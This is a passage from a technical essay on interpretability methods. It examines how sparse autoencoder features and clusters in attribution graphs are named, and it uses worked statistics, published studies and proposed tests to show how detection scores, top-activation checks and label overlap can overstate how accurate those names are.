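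A feature for headings or field labels would behave much the same way. It could fire on an official document and on the part of a software file where "AssemblyCulture" appears beside fields for the title and version. This is only a guess, but it would explain both labels as well as the peaks, and a single document about Texas can't rule it out.

It is also unclear what the automatic label describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) explains that a language model normally writes such labels from a feature's top-activating examples. Some methods, such as Patel and colleagues', also use the output tokens that the feature promotes. If "AssemblyCulture" came from a list of output tokens, it doesn't conflict with "(texas) related", because it describes the feature's effect, not the kind of text that activates it. The label could also be noise. When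 Birardi and Paulo changed Gemma-2-2B's activations too strongly, the model sometimes output "AddTagHelper", another fragment of Microsoft code, in response to a question about a state capital.

### How surprising a match is

Birardi reports one matching document, but how well it supports the name depends on how many of the other top texts also match. The name would have strong support if 18 of the top 20 were about Texas, but if this document were the only one, the other 19 would be evidence against the name.

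A match is also weaker evidence the more often Texas comes up in the corpus. If 1% of passages mention Texas and a feature has no connection with it, the chance that at least one of the feature's top 20 passages mentions Texas is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The word "related" makes a match more likely, since a passage about Houston or the Alamo would also count. If 5% of passages are related to Texas, the chance of at least one match rises to 64%. At that same rate, the chance of ten or more matches is about one in 100 million. Counting the matches takes a few minutes and is far more informative than checking whether there is at least one.

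There were also 39 named features to choose a good example from. If each had an 18% chance of matching by luck, about seven would do so. Birardi acknowledges that a systematic comparison across all 39 would make the case stronger.

He also knew the name when he read the document. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators often saw patterns in random sentences, even when they had no name to look for. Patel and colleagues point out that people who interpret a graph also draw on the prompt and the surrounding features. This context often helps, but someone who has just read a prompt about Dallas is more likely to notice "Texas" in a long document than someone who has just read one about software.

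Birardi reports that his names often agree with Neuronpedia's labels for features with one clear meaning. This agreement isn't fully independent, because he worked out the roles by printing the activations for the Dallas graph, annotating them by hand over several days and comparing the results with Neuronpedia's pages for the same features.

An easy blind test would be to show the unlabeled top passages of five features to a reader who hasn't seen the graph, and ask them to match the passages to the five names. A reader who guesses will get one match right on average, however many features there are, and has a 1 in 120 chance of getting all five right. The test is harder and more useful if some names are close in meaning, such as "Texas" and "Dallas".

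Even a perfect result would apply only to the top passages. A list of top activations leaves out any text about Texas on which the feature doesn't activate, and all texts on which it activates weakly.

### Perfect agreement and a poor name

An invented case shows how much this can hide. Suppose that a corpus has 50 million tokens, of which 3,000 are "Texas". A feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 300 of them "Texas", and its 20 strongest activations are all on that word. Someone names it "Texas":

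- Agreement with the top activations = 20/20 = 100%
- Precision = 300/1,000 = 30%
- Coverage = 300/3,000 = 10%

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the name, and coverage is the share of matching text on which the feature fires. Here the name is wrong for seven out of ten firings, and the feature fails to fire on nine out of ten occurrences of the word.

The feature still has a real connection with Texas. Only 0.006% of the tokens in the corpus are "Texas", so the word is 5,000 times as common among the feature's firings as in the corpus. The top 20 show this connection but not what else the feature does.

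The firings could be distributed like this:

| Rank by activation | Tokens | Average activation | On "Texas" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 100% |
| 21–200 | 180 | 25 | 140 | 78% |
| 201–500 | 300 | 10 | 100 | 33% |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 3 | 40 | 8% |

Precision depends on how strong an activation must be to count. If only the strongest 200 firings count, precision is 80%, but coverage falls to about 5%. If each firing counts in proportion to its activation, precision is 55%, because "Texas" accounts for 5,420 of the 9,800 total activation.

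For an attribution graph, the relevant row is the one containing the feature's activation on the seed prompt. If that activation is 10, the name has about a one in three chance of describing what the feature is responding to, even though every passage among the feature's top activations fits the name.

Changing the name can raise one measure and lower the other. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 firings are on the names of US states, which occur 60,000 times in the corpus. The name "US states" then has a precision of 90% but a coverage of 1.5%. Suppose also that 280 of the 1,000 firings are on "Texas" in postal addresses, where the word occurs 350 times. The name "Texas in a postal address" then has a coverage of 80% but a precision of 28%.

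People who label features seem to know that short names often fit only partly. McCann examined 722 features that experts had annotated by hand in two small models. Seventy of the features had an extra note, and 39 of those notes contained a qualification such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". Anyone who copies only the name into a diagram loses the qualification.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

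Researchers usually can't read enough passages to measure precision and coverage by hand, so they ask a language model to judge whether a description predicts when a feature fires. According to McCann, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Paulo, later Birardi's co-author, and colleagues then compared several ways of scoring descriptions of sparse features and released tools for them. Three of these use only activations:

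- Detection: the judge reads the description and a passage, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage.
- Fuzzing: the judge reads the description and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether they are the tokens on which the feature fires.
- Simulation: a language model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

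Detection needs only one judgment per passage, but a description can score well for the wrong reason. A judge given the description "Texas" would correctly predict that feature 12928 fires on the Texas government document, even if the feature were responding to a heading. Fuzzing would expose this mistake because the marked tokens would be in the heading.

The simulation score reflects the strength of each activation as well as its position, but it depends heavily on the texts used. If each firing of the invented feature has the average activation of its row, and the simulator predicts 1 on "Texas" and 0 everywhere else, the correlation is about 0.74 on only the 1,000 passages where the feature fires, with 50 tokens each. For the same feature and description, the correlation over the whole corpus is about 0.23, because the simulator also predicts a response on 2,700 occurrences of "Texas"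 where the feature does not fire.

### Why broad descriptions score well

A detection test typically contains equal numbers of passages that activate the feature and random passages that don't. If the judge applies the description correctly, the score is:

accuracy = (P + 1 − r) / 2

P is the share of activating passages that fit the description, and r is the share of other passages that fit. If the activating passages are a fair sample, P is the name's precision. Coverage affects the score only through r, which is tiny for any topic rare in the corpus.

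To apply this to the invented feature, divide the corpus into a million passages of 50 tokens and assume that no passage contains more than one firing or more than one state name:

| Description | Precision | Coverage | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas in a postal address" | 28% | 80% | 64.0% |
| "Texas" | 30% | 10% | 64.9% |
| "US states" | 90% | 1.5% | 92.0% |

The score depends on precision and hardly at all on coverage. "US states" scores 92% although the feature is inactive on more than 98% of state names. If the activating passages all came from the top 20, "Texas" would score almost 100%.

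A better description might combine the two ideas, as in "US states in postal addresses". If the corpus contains 1,100 such tokens and the feature fires on 880 of them, coverage rises from 1.5% to 80%, but the detection score rises only from 92% to 94%. Someone who chooses descriptions by score therefore has little reason to look for the restriction that makes the description accurate.

According to McCann, Ma and colleagues formalised this preference for broad descriptions as a recall bias. The term can be confusing because precision and recall swap places depending on what counts as the detector. If the feature is a detector for Texas, recall is the share of "Texas" tokens it fires on, which is its coverage. In "recall bias", the description is the detector for the feature's firings, so recall is the share of those firings that the description fits, which is the name's precision. The tests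 therefore reward high precision and neglect coverage.

Random passages do limit how broad a description can be and still score well. If "places" fits 95% of the activating passages and 30% of the random ones, it scores 82.5%, which is lower than "US states". The bias therefore mainly favours descriptions that are broader than the feature but still rare in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues proposed replacing the random passages with ones that are close in meaning to the description but don't activate the feature, which makes r much larger for overly broad descriptions.

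A single score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a description makes. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the description fits 80% of activating passages and none of the others, or that it fits every activating passage and 20% of the others. Reporting P and r separately would distinguish these cases. Patel and colleagues' text-detection scores for clusters have the same ambiguity. A high score also doesn't show that the description fits only one feature, since other features may have the same name.

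### High scores for partly random features

These scores should also be compared with those of features that nobody expects to mean anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison by training ordinary sparse autoencoders alongside versions in which part of the network stayed random or nearly so. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of web text.

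A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for reconstructing the model's activity. The researchers tested three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: each direction is random and never changes.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction).
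- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which texts activate a feature, and training changes only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They scored 200 random features from each version with a detection test. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description from up to 15 of the feature's top-activating passages. A separate copy then judged 50 passages that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that didn't. This is fairer than using top activations for both steps.

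Features from one type of fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, and those from the soft-frozen baseline averaged 0.88, although the paper's abstract gives 0.87. The trained features therefore scored only 0.02 or 0.03 above the baseline, much less than their 0.40 margin over guessing, which scores 0.5.

However, the soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of around 0.02 with any meaningful direction, and a 37-degree turn can raise that to about 0.6. The encoder is also free to learn, so training still determines when a feature fires, which is what the detection test measures. It is therefore less surprising than it first appears that the soft-frozen version scores close to the trained features.

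The frozen encoder tests names that come from texts more directly, because random weights largely determine which texts activate each feature. Its features did much worse, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7, so training does make features easier to describe.

Yet 30% is a lot for features with random encoders. On 100 passages, guessing gives an average score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so luck would almost never produce 0.7. The descriptions for these features therefore predict when they fire. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found that random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as its neurons did. Models seem to represent similar texts in similar ways, so even an arbitrary direction can pick out texts with something in common.

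The descriptions can also look ordinary. For high-scoring features from the restricted versions, Korznikov and colleagues show descriptions about future events and deadlines, measurements and quantities, and words for kindness and other good qualities. All three are fairly broad, which tends to raise scores on a detection test. A researcher who found them in an attribution graph would have no obvious reason to doubt them.

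The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to see whether sparse autoencoders would find them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth found 43%. Those three still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. So an autoencoder can reconstruct its data reasonably well without finding most of the features that produced it.

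In 2025, Heap and colleagues extended the comparison by randomising the language model itself. They found that sparse autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on trained and randomly weighted transformers, as Birardi and Paulo note. One likely reason is that even a random network receives different inputs for different words. A feature could fire reliably on "Texas", and that name would predict its activations well, even though the network had learned nothing about the state.

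In that case, the name would be correct as a claim about inputs. But it would be wrong to infer that the network has a concept of Texas or uses one to answer questions, which is what most readers want to learn from an attribution graph. The random clusters of Patel and colleagues don't address this problem, because their members are ordinary trained features. Comparing a grouping with them can show whether it is better than chance, but not whether its members are units that the model uses.

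Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of current tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They didn't test transcoders, which most attribution graphs use, and don't claim the same gaps would appear with them. Someone with a new dictionary could train the restricted versions alongside it and report all the scores together. Each dictionary in their experiments took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, which is practical for a research group but not for someone who only wants to name the clusters in one graph.

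### Checks that repeat the naming rule

A check can also show little because it uses the same measurements as the naming rule. Birardi compared five cluster names from the Dallas graph with the words where each cluster's aggregated activation was highest. All five matched, and he reported full naming accuracy.

Three of the five clusters were "(Texas) related", "(capital) related" and "(containing) related". Such clusters are named after the word with the highest aggregated activation, so a mismatch could only have meant an error in the code. The other two, "Texas" and "Dallas", are named from their members' highest activation on a content word, so a match was almost as certain.

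Birardi's own list of clusters shows that "Say (Austin)" and "is" had the most influence on the answer. The check includes neither, although he described its five clusters as the most influential. "Say (Austin)" would have been a more interesting case because the word with the highest activation probably wouldn't have matched the name. All 11 of its features peak on function words such as "is" and "the".

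The same problem affects his main comparison of clustering methods. He took 172 features from the graph for Michael Jordan's sport and grouped them in three ways: by his own procedure, by the cosine similarity of their activations, and by their layer and influence.

| Measure | Birardi's procedure | Cosine similarity | Layer and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-token consistency | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
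| Similarity of activation patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Spread of sparsity ratios (lower is better) | 0.255 | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Peak-token consistency is the share of samples whose peak token is the most common peak token in their cluster. Birardi's procedure forms clusters using peak tokens, so the clusters should score well on this measure even if their samples have little else in common.

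A made-up example shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose each feature is measured on five probes, and its peak in each probe falls at random on one of ten words. We name each feature after the word at its strongest peak and group the features by name. Every feature in the "Texas" cluster has at least one peak on "Texas", and each of its other four peaks has a one in ten chance of being on "Texas" too. The expected consistency is (1 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = 0.28, compared with about 0.10 for large random clusters. Grouping by name makes the score 2.8 times as high, although the data contain no pattern. In Birardi's comparison, his procedure scored 2.3 times as high as cosine clustering.

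The real data surely contain some pattern, and the invented case doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the rule. But a score of 0.425 isn't high in absolute terms, since it means that more than half of the samples peak on a token other than the most common one in their cluster.

The measure also does not depend on the cluster's name. A cluster called "Say (Austin)" would score 1 if all its features peaked on "is", even if some of them were features for "Say (Sacramento)".

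Another doubt is that cosine clustering was a weak method to compare against. It groups features with similar activations, so one would expect it to do well on the similarity of activation patterns, but it scored only 0.130. Perhaps the clustering and the measure used different sets of numbers, or the method put most features into one large, mixed cluster and left the rest nearly alone. Birardi notes that it gave well-separated clusters only when they shrank to almost single features.

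Grouping by layer and influence did much better than Birardi's procedure on the silhouette score, a general measure of separation (0.707 versus 0.124). Birardi attributes this to features in different layers being easy to separate and doesn't regard it as evidence of meaning. The same caution should apply to peak-token consistency, where his own method has a built-in advantage. He also notes that he ran no significance tests, and the comparison covers only one graph.

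Two other scores measure how much of a graph the chosen features account for. Replacement is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes through these features, and completeness is the share of incoming connections, weighted by influence, that come from them. For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo report replacement of 0.53 and completeness of 0.83 for their clusters, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for a human annotation. But their clusters contain 458 features, compared with 21 in the human annotation. Birardi found that both scores hardly change when the same features are grouped differently, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a cluster has the right members or the right name.

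In their 2026 paper, Birardi and Paulo no longer compare their clusters with other ways of grouping features, because they consider none of them an established baseline. They rely mainly on interventions instead. Peak tokens could still be tested fairly by naming and grouping the features with some of the probes and calculating peak-token consistency on the others. With five probes, each could serve as the test once while the other four are used for naming and grouping. This would require no further runs of the model, because the measurements already exist.

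## Testing a name on texts and features chosen to refute it

Holding out one probe tests a name on a new sentence, but that sentence still covers the same subjects as the others. A harder test uses texts and features chosen because the name is likely to fail on them. The table gives four ways to do this, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Test | What the researcher examines | Error it can expose |
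|---|---|---|
| Near-miss texts | Sentences that differ from the name in one respect | The feature responds to something broader than the name, or to something else |
| Random firings | Texts from the feature's whole range of activation | The name fits only the strongest firings |
| New matching texts | Fresh sentences that fit the name | The feature misses much of what the name covers |
| Neighbouring features | Features that fire on similar texts | The name fits other features equally well |

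### Near-miss texts

Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that their probes are all positive variations on the seed prompt. They suggest adding near-miss probes, which differ from the seed in one concept that the model might confuse with another, but leave this for future work.

None of the probes for the "Hopper" feature names another painter. Two extra sentences would separate the main explanations, if the researcher measures the activation on the last word:

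| What the feature responds to | "A famous painter is Edward Hopper" | "A famous painter is Claude Monet" | "A famous computer scientist is Grace Hopper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painter Edward Hopper | High | Low | Low |
| Painters in general | High | High | Low |
| The surname "Hopper" | High | Low | High |

Some evidence already counts against the narrow name. In the probe "A famous painting is Nighthawks", the feature reaches 13.5 on "painting", before the model has seen anything connected with Hopper. It reaches only 10.1 on the seed prompt, where the model has to give the first name of the painter of *Nighthawks*. Replacing *Nighthawks* with *Guernica* in the seed prompt would show whether the feature's activation there depends on Hopper.

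A strong response to Monet would refute the name "Hopper". A weak response would rule out the name "painters", but not "American painters" or "painters of city life". The next test should use a closer near miss, such as Georgia O'Keeffe. It also helps to decide in advance what counts as a response, for example half the activation on "Hopper", because afterwards it is tempting to choose a threshold that keeps the name.

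The obvious test of the name "Island" is to compare Rhode Island with Long Island. The feature reaches between 8.1 and 9.6 on "Island" in the probes that mention the state. A similar value for Long Island would suggest that it responds to the word, and a value near zero that it responds to the state. The name would be incomplete either way, because neither explanation accounts for the feature's highest activation, 11.5, which comes in a sentence about seats of government that doesn't mention Rhode Island.

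Near misses can also separate two things that usually occur together. After an intervention on a question about Windows gave the wrong kind of answer, Birardi and Paulo suspected that their "company" clusters represent products instead of their makers. They could test this by comparing the clusters' responses to the texts "The company that makes Windows" and "The company that makes Excel". Both texts refer to Microsoft, so a cluster for companies should respond similarly to them.

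### Firings from the whole range

A researcher can write near misses only for explanations they have thought of. A random sample of all the tokens on which the feature fires in a large corpus can reveal others.

Such a sample looks very different from the top activations. The invented "Texas" feature in the previous section fires 1,000 times, and its 20 strongest firings are all on "Texas". On average, a random sample of 20 would contain 0.4 firings from the top 20, 3.6 from ranks 21 to 200, 6 from ranks 201 to 500 and 10 from the weakest half. About 6 of the 20 would be on "Texas".

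Random firings can also be used to choose a feature's name. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use features to search and compare collections of documents. They describe a labelling method that gives a language model ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't. This suits their work because they often record only whether a feature fires in a document, so a weak firing counts as much as a strong one.

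They still check the labels. When comparing the outputs of different models, they relabelled the 200 features whose frequencies differed most, turned the labels into hypotheses, and had a language model check each hypothesis against every response. In a separate search task, relabelling the features on two corpora improved the results for similar texts, so a label based on a random sample also depends on the corpus the sample comes from.

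The drawback of a purely random sample is that most of it may consist of very weak firings. One solution is to sample equally from several bands of activation and weight the results by the size of each band. For the invented feature, this gives

0.02 × 100% + 0.18 × 78% + 0.30 × 33% + 0.50 × 8% ≈ 30%,

which is its precision over all firings. For an attribution graph, the researcher should take extra texts from the band that contains the activation on the seed prompt.

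### How many firings to check

Suppose that a researcher draws 20 firings at random and all of them fit the name. If the true share of exceptions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%. A name that is wrong for one firing in eight could therefore easily pass.

| Firings checked | Upper bound with no exceptions | Upper bound with one exception |
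|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

With no exceptions, the bound is roughly 3/n, so halving it takes about twice as many texts.

The calculation assumes that every firing had the same chance of selection, so it doesn't apply to the 20 strongest firings. For the invented feature, those 20 are all "Texas", and the calculation would put the share of exceptions below 14%, when the true share is 70%. In a random sample of 20 firings from that feature, all 20 would be "Texas" less than once in ten billion attempts.

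Randomly drawn firings can also be less informative if several come from the same document. Five firings from a page of Texas addresses, for example, might all fit the name for the same reason. Taking at most one firing per document reduces this problem.

Checking 59 firings for each of the 57 features in a cluster takes 3,363 judgments, which is feasible for a language model but not for most people. Sampling from the cluster's pooled firings takes fewer judgments, but most of the sample could come from a few very active features, leaving the others barely checked. A researcher could instead check a random selection of the features thoroughly. But even if 20 of the 57 all fit the name, it could still be wrong for up to six of the remaining 37 at the same 95% level.

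### New texts that fit the name

Sampling a feature's firings can't reveal the texts on which it should have fired but didn't. To measure coverage, the researcher needs texts chosen without regard to whether the feature fires on them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed an automatic test of whether a feature fires on new texts similar to those that activate it. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 short passages that activated the feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

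GPT-4.1 mini didn't receive a description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, and the researchers think the descriptions were often too general. This is consistent with how broad descriptions tend to score well on detection tests.

They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features with a standard interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a feature that responds to 80% of suitable texts has about a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. The same feature would score 0.2 or less only about once in 13,000 tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

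The new passages also seem to have been fair tests. Annotators compared passages with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated.

The results cover only fairly common and simple features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. The others either fired too rarely in 2 million tokens or often stopped firing when the researchers cut the surrounding text to ten tokens on each side. The second filter would remove features that depend on a long context.

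High sensitivity doesn't show that the name is right either. If all the examples for the invented "Texas" feature came from postal addresses, the new passages would be addresses too, and the feature would respond to most of them but still miss nine in ten occurrences of "Texas" in the corpus. To test the name, someone has to write texts from the name alone, including news reports, recipes and conversations about Texas.

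Running both versions is useful. If the feature responds to passages modelled on its examples but not to passages written from its name, the name is probably too broad or wrong. If it responds to neither, rewording the name is unlikely to help, because the feature is unreliable even on texts like its examples.

### Coverage of a whole cluster

Low coverage in one member of a cluster may not matter. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, a known problem in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one takes over. A "math" feature might not fire on passages about algebra because an "algebra" feature fires there instead. If both belong to a cluster called "math", the cluster still covers those passages.

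The researcher should also record how often at least one feature in the cluster fires. Five features that each respond to 40% of texts about Texas would together cover 92% of those texts if their failures were independent, but only 40% if they all responded to the same texts.

This combined measure becomes too easy to satisfy as clusters grow. If each of 57 features fired on a random 5% of texts, at least one would fire on about 95% of them, whatever the subject. The test must also include texts that don't fit the name. If a large cluster called "Texas" fires as often on passages about cooking as on passages about Texas, its firing is no evidence for the name.

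### Features that disappear after a paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested coverage in TopK autoencoders, which score every feature and allow only the k highest-scoring ones to be active. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase each text, and people checked that the meaning was the same. Sensitivity here is the chance that a feature active on the original is still active on the paraphrase.

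In their main experiments, on GPT-2, the researchers varied the number of features in the dictionary, called its width, separately from k. They grouped features by how often they fire and found the largest losses among those active 0.5% to 5% of the time:

| Setting | Average sensitivity of these features |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 features | 0.575 |
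| 6,144 features | 0.589 |
| 12,288 features | 0.570 |

A larger k improved reconstruction but made the features less reliable, so someone who chose dictionaries by reconstruction alone would pick those with less reliable features. Width had little effect on reliability.

The likely cause is competition between features near the cutoff. Huang and colleagues divided individual firings into eight groups by how far the feature's score exceeded the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94% of the firings in the group closest to the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest above it. A small change in the scores can push a borderline feature out even if the model still represents the same meaning. If something similar happens in the dictionaries behind attribution graphs, a feature that is barely active on the seed prompt might not appear after a slight rewording.

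A second test shows that the result depends on the texts. The same GPT-2 dictionaries scored 0.585 on the first 148 pairs but 0.467 on 1,712 new ones. A modified training method, designed to keep a text's active features above their competitors on its paraphrase, raised the score on the new pairs to 0.555. It also helped slightly on a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946), but not on Gemma-2-9B (0.647 to 0.639).

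These rates don't transfer directly to named clusters. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activity over all the tokens in a text before measuring the features, whereas an attribution graph records features token by token. Even the features they call "rare" are quite common, because they excluded features that fired less than 0.5% of the time from the sensitivity averages. In the widest GPT-2 dictionary, this removed roughly 8,800 of the about 11,900 features that were ever active. Some losses are also legitimate, since a feature for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes the word.

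The two studies also disagree about the effect of the number of active features. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from about 0.93 with 65,000 features to about 0.86 with a million. At a fixed width, however, dictionaries with more active features were more sensitive, not less. The difference might come from the type of dictionary, since their largest experiments used autoencoders with a separate threshold for each feature instead of a fixed k. It might also come from the texts, or from Huang and colleagues' focus on less common features. Until someone runs both tests on the same dictionaries, measuring a cluster's coverage directly is safer than inferring it from the dictionary's settings.

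### Many features with the same label

A name can pass all the tests on texts and still not distinguish the feature from its neighbours. McCann reported in May 2026 that the 722 expert-labelled features he examined have only 235 different labels, and that 82.1% share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features.

The total of 722 is slightly uncertain. McCann lists 470 features from Gemma-2-2B and 277 from Pythia 70M, a much smaller open model, with one duplicate, which would make the total 746. Correcting it would hardly change the overall result.

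He measures how much the labels reveal in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Identifying one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits, or 9.50 for 722 features. If n_a features share label a, then reading the label leaves log₂ n_a bits still to find. The average information in a label is therefore

I = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) × log₂ n_a = 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits.

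The labels thus provide 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to choosing among about seven equally likely candidates. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the missing information, because it applies to 14% of the features and leaves 6.66 bits missing for each.

A researcher usually knows which model and layer a feature comes from, which removes some of the ambiguity, but this doesn't always help. The label "she" covers ten features in one part of one layer, and "he" covers nine. The 82.1% figure may be unusually high because the labels come from work that included a study of subject–verb agreement, where many features concern singular and plural words. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more but hasn't measured this.

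### Why detection scores miss the overlap

A detection test compares one description with the firings of one feature. If two features have the same description and fire on the same texts, they must get the same score, and the test doesn't show that the other feature exists. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 for all 101 features, and every score could be correct without helping anyone tell the features apart.

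McCann proves this only for features that fire on exactly the same test texts, and features that share a label often don't. The annotators noted algebra for some "plural nouns" features and scientific writing for others, so these features' detection scores could differ. But a lower score would suggest that the description is inaccurate, not that another feature fits it better.

He proposes a discrimination score that brings the neighbours into the test:

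1. For feature f, find the k other features whose firings overlap most with its own.
2. For each neighbour g, choose m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
3. Give a language model the description of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
4. Count the share of pairs in which it gives the higher probability to the text that really activates f.

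Suppose feature f responds to plural nouns in algebra and feature g to plural nouns in scientific papers. A language model sees one text that activates f and one that activates g, and must use a description of f to choose the text that activates it. Both texts look equally likely if the description is "plural nouns", but the model should choose correctly if it is "plural nouns in algebra".

McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, or 32 pairs per feature. He doesn't test the score, and its definition needs two additions. It gives no credit for ties, so a language model that assigns 0.9 to both texts would score 0 instead of the 0.5 that McCann expects from an uninformative description. Counting ties as half would fix this. The score is also undefined for a neighbour that fires on exactly the same texts as the feature, because there are no suitable pairs. Researchers should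 report these neighbours separately instead of leaving them out, because they overlap with the feature completely.

His alternative, which needs less computation, is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. But the penalty is easy to avoid, because changing one feature's label to "nouns in the plural" would remove that feature's penalty without making its description any more informative.

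### When a shared name does harm

The simple penalty would be a mistake for clusters, because a cluster's name is supposed to apply to several features. Correctly grouping six "Texas" features with detection scores of 0.95 would lower each score to 0.16. McCann recognises that a model may have a good reason to represent one concept in several layers, but leaves open how to separate harmless from harmful sharing.

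Features can share a name harmlessly if swapping one for another wouldn't change what the reader concludes. For example, two features in neighbouring layers might both fire on Texan cities and promote the same later features. Putting them in a single "Texas" box hides which layer did what, but the explanation is still right.

The harm comes from merging features that act differently, such as a "Texas" feature that responds to "Dallas" and one that responds mainly to the word "Texas". Some of the annotators' notes on "plural nouns" describe features that predict "are" or "were", which is a claim about output. Other notes describe only the kind of text.

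Opposite effects are worse because they can cancel out. If one feature in a box adds 0.8 to the score of "Austin" and another subtracts 0.6, together they add only 0.2, so the box looks unimportant even though both features have a large effect. Patel and colleagues reduce this risk with a rule that keeps "say X" apart from "suppress X", but none of Birardi and Paulo's four roles is for features that suppress a word.

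A researcher can adapt the discrimination test by comparing clusters instead of individual features. The name "Texas" should help a judge tell texts that activate the "Texas" cluster from those that activate "Oklahoma" or "Dallas", but it needn't distinguish one Texas feature from another. Within the cluster, the researcher can compare when the members fire and where their strongest edges lead. The researcher must also compare the tokens they promote and suppress, since features with opposite effects may fire on the same texts. If the members differ in a way that matters to the explanation, the researcher should split the cluster.

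## Testing a name by changing the model's activations

Features that fire on the same texts can affect the output differently, and recording their activations on more texts won't show the difference. To find out what a feature does, a researcher has to change its activation and see how the output changes. This tests whether the name is right about the feature's effect on the output. If the output doesn't change, the name may still be right about what the feature detects, because a feature can reliably detect "Texas" on a prompt where the rest of the model doesn't use that information.

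### Present in the model but not used

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the two claims separately on 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4-written descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On new sentences, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, a figure the paper calls precision. Only 50% of the phrases that made the neurons fire fit the descriptions, which the paper calls recall.

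To test the output claim, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. The model normally completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a set of neurons represents the year, giving them the values they had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers ran similar tests for verbs, times and locations, including one about capital cities.

The descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons affected the answers. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons that fired on the relevant words but not on others worked much better still, and in the first layer the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

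Huang, Geiger and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. That is a good reason to intervene on whole clusters, but a successful intervention doesn't show which members of the cluster were responsible.

Scores for sparse features can be just as misleading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients used to select features with the effects of changing those features. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and between 21% and 50% of them had the wrong sign, depending on the setting. An attribution score had the right sign in at least 379 of 380 cases. This is mildly encouraging for attribution graphs, whose edges are also estimates of effects.

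An effect measured on one prompt may not hold on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work on steering, which means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. In that work, the effects of steering varied with the wording of the prompt and were sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended.

### Describing a feature by what it promotes

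A feature's name can also be based on its effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on texts about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, these two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

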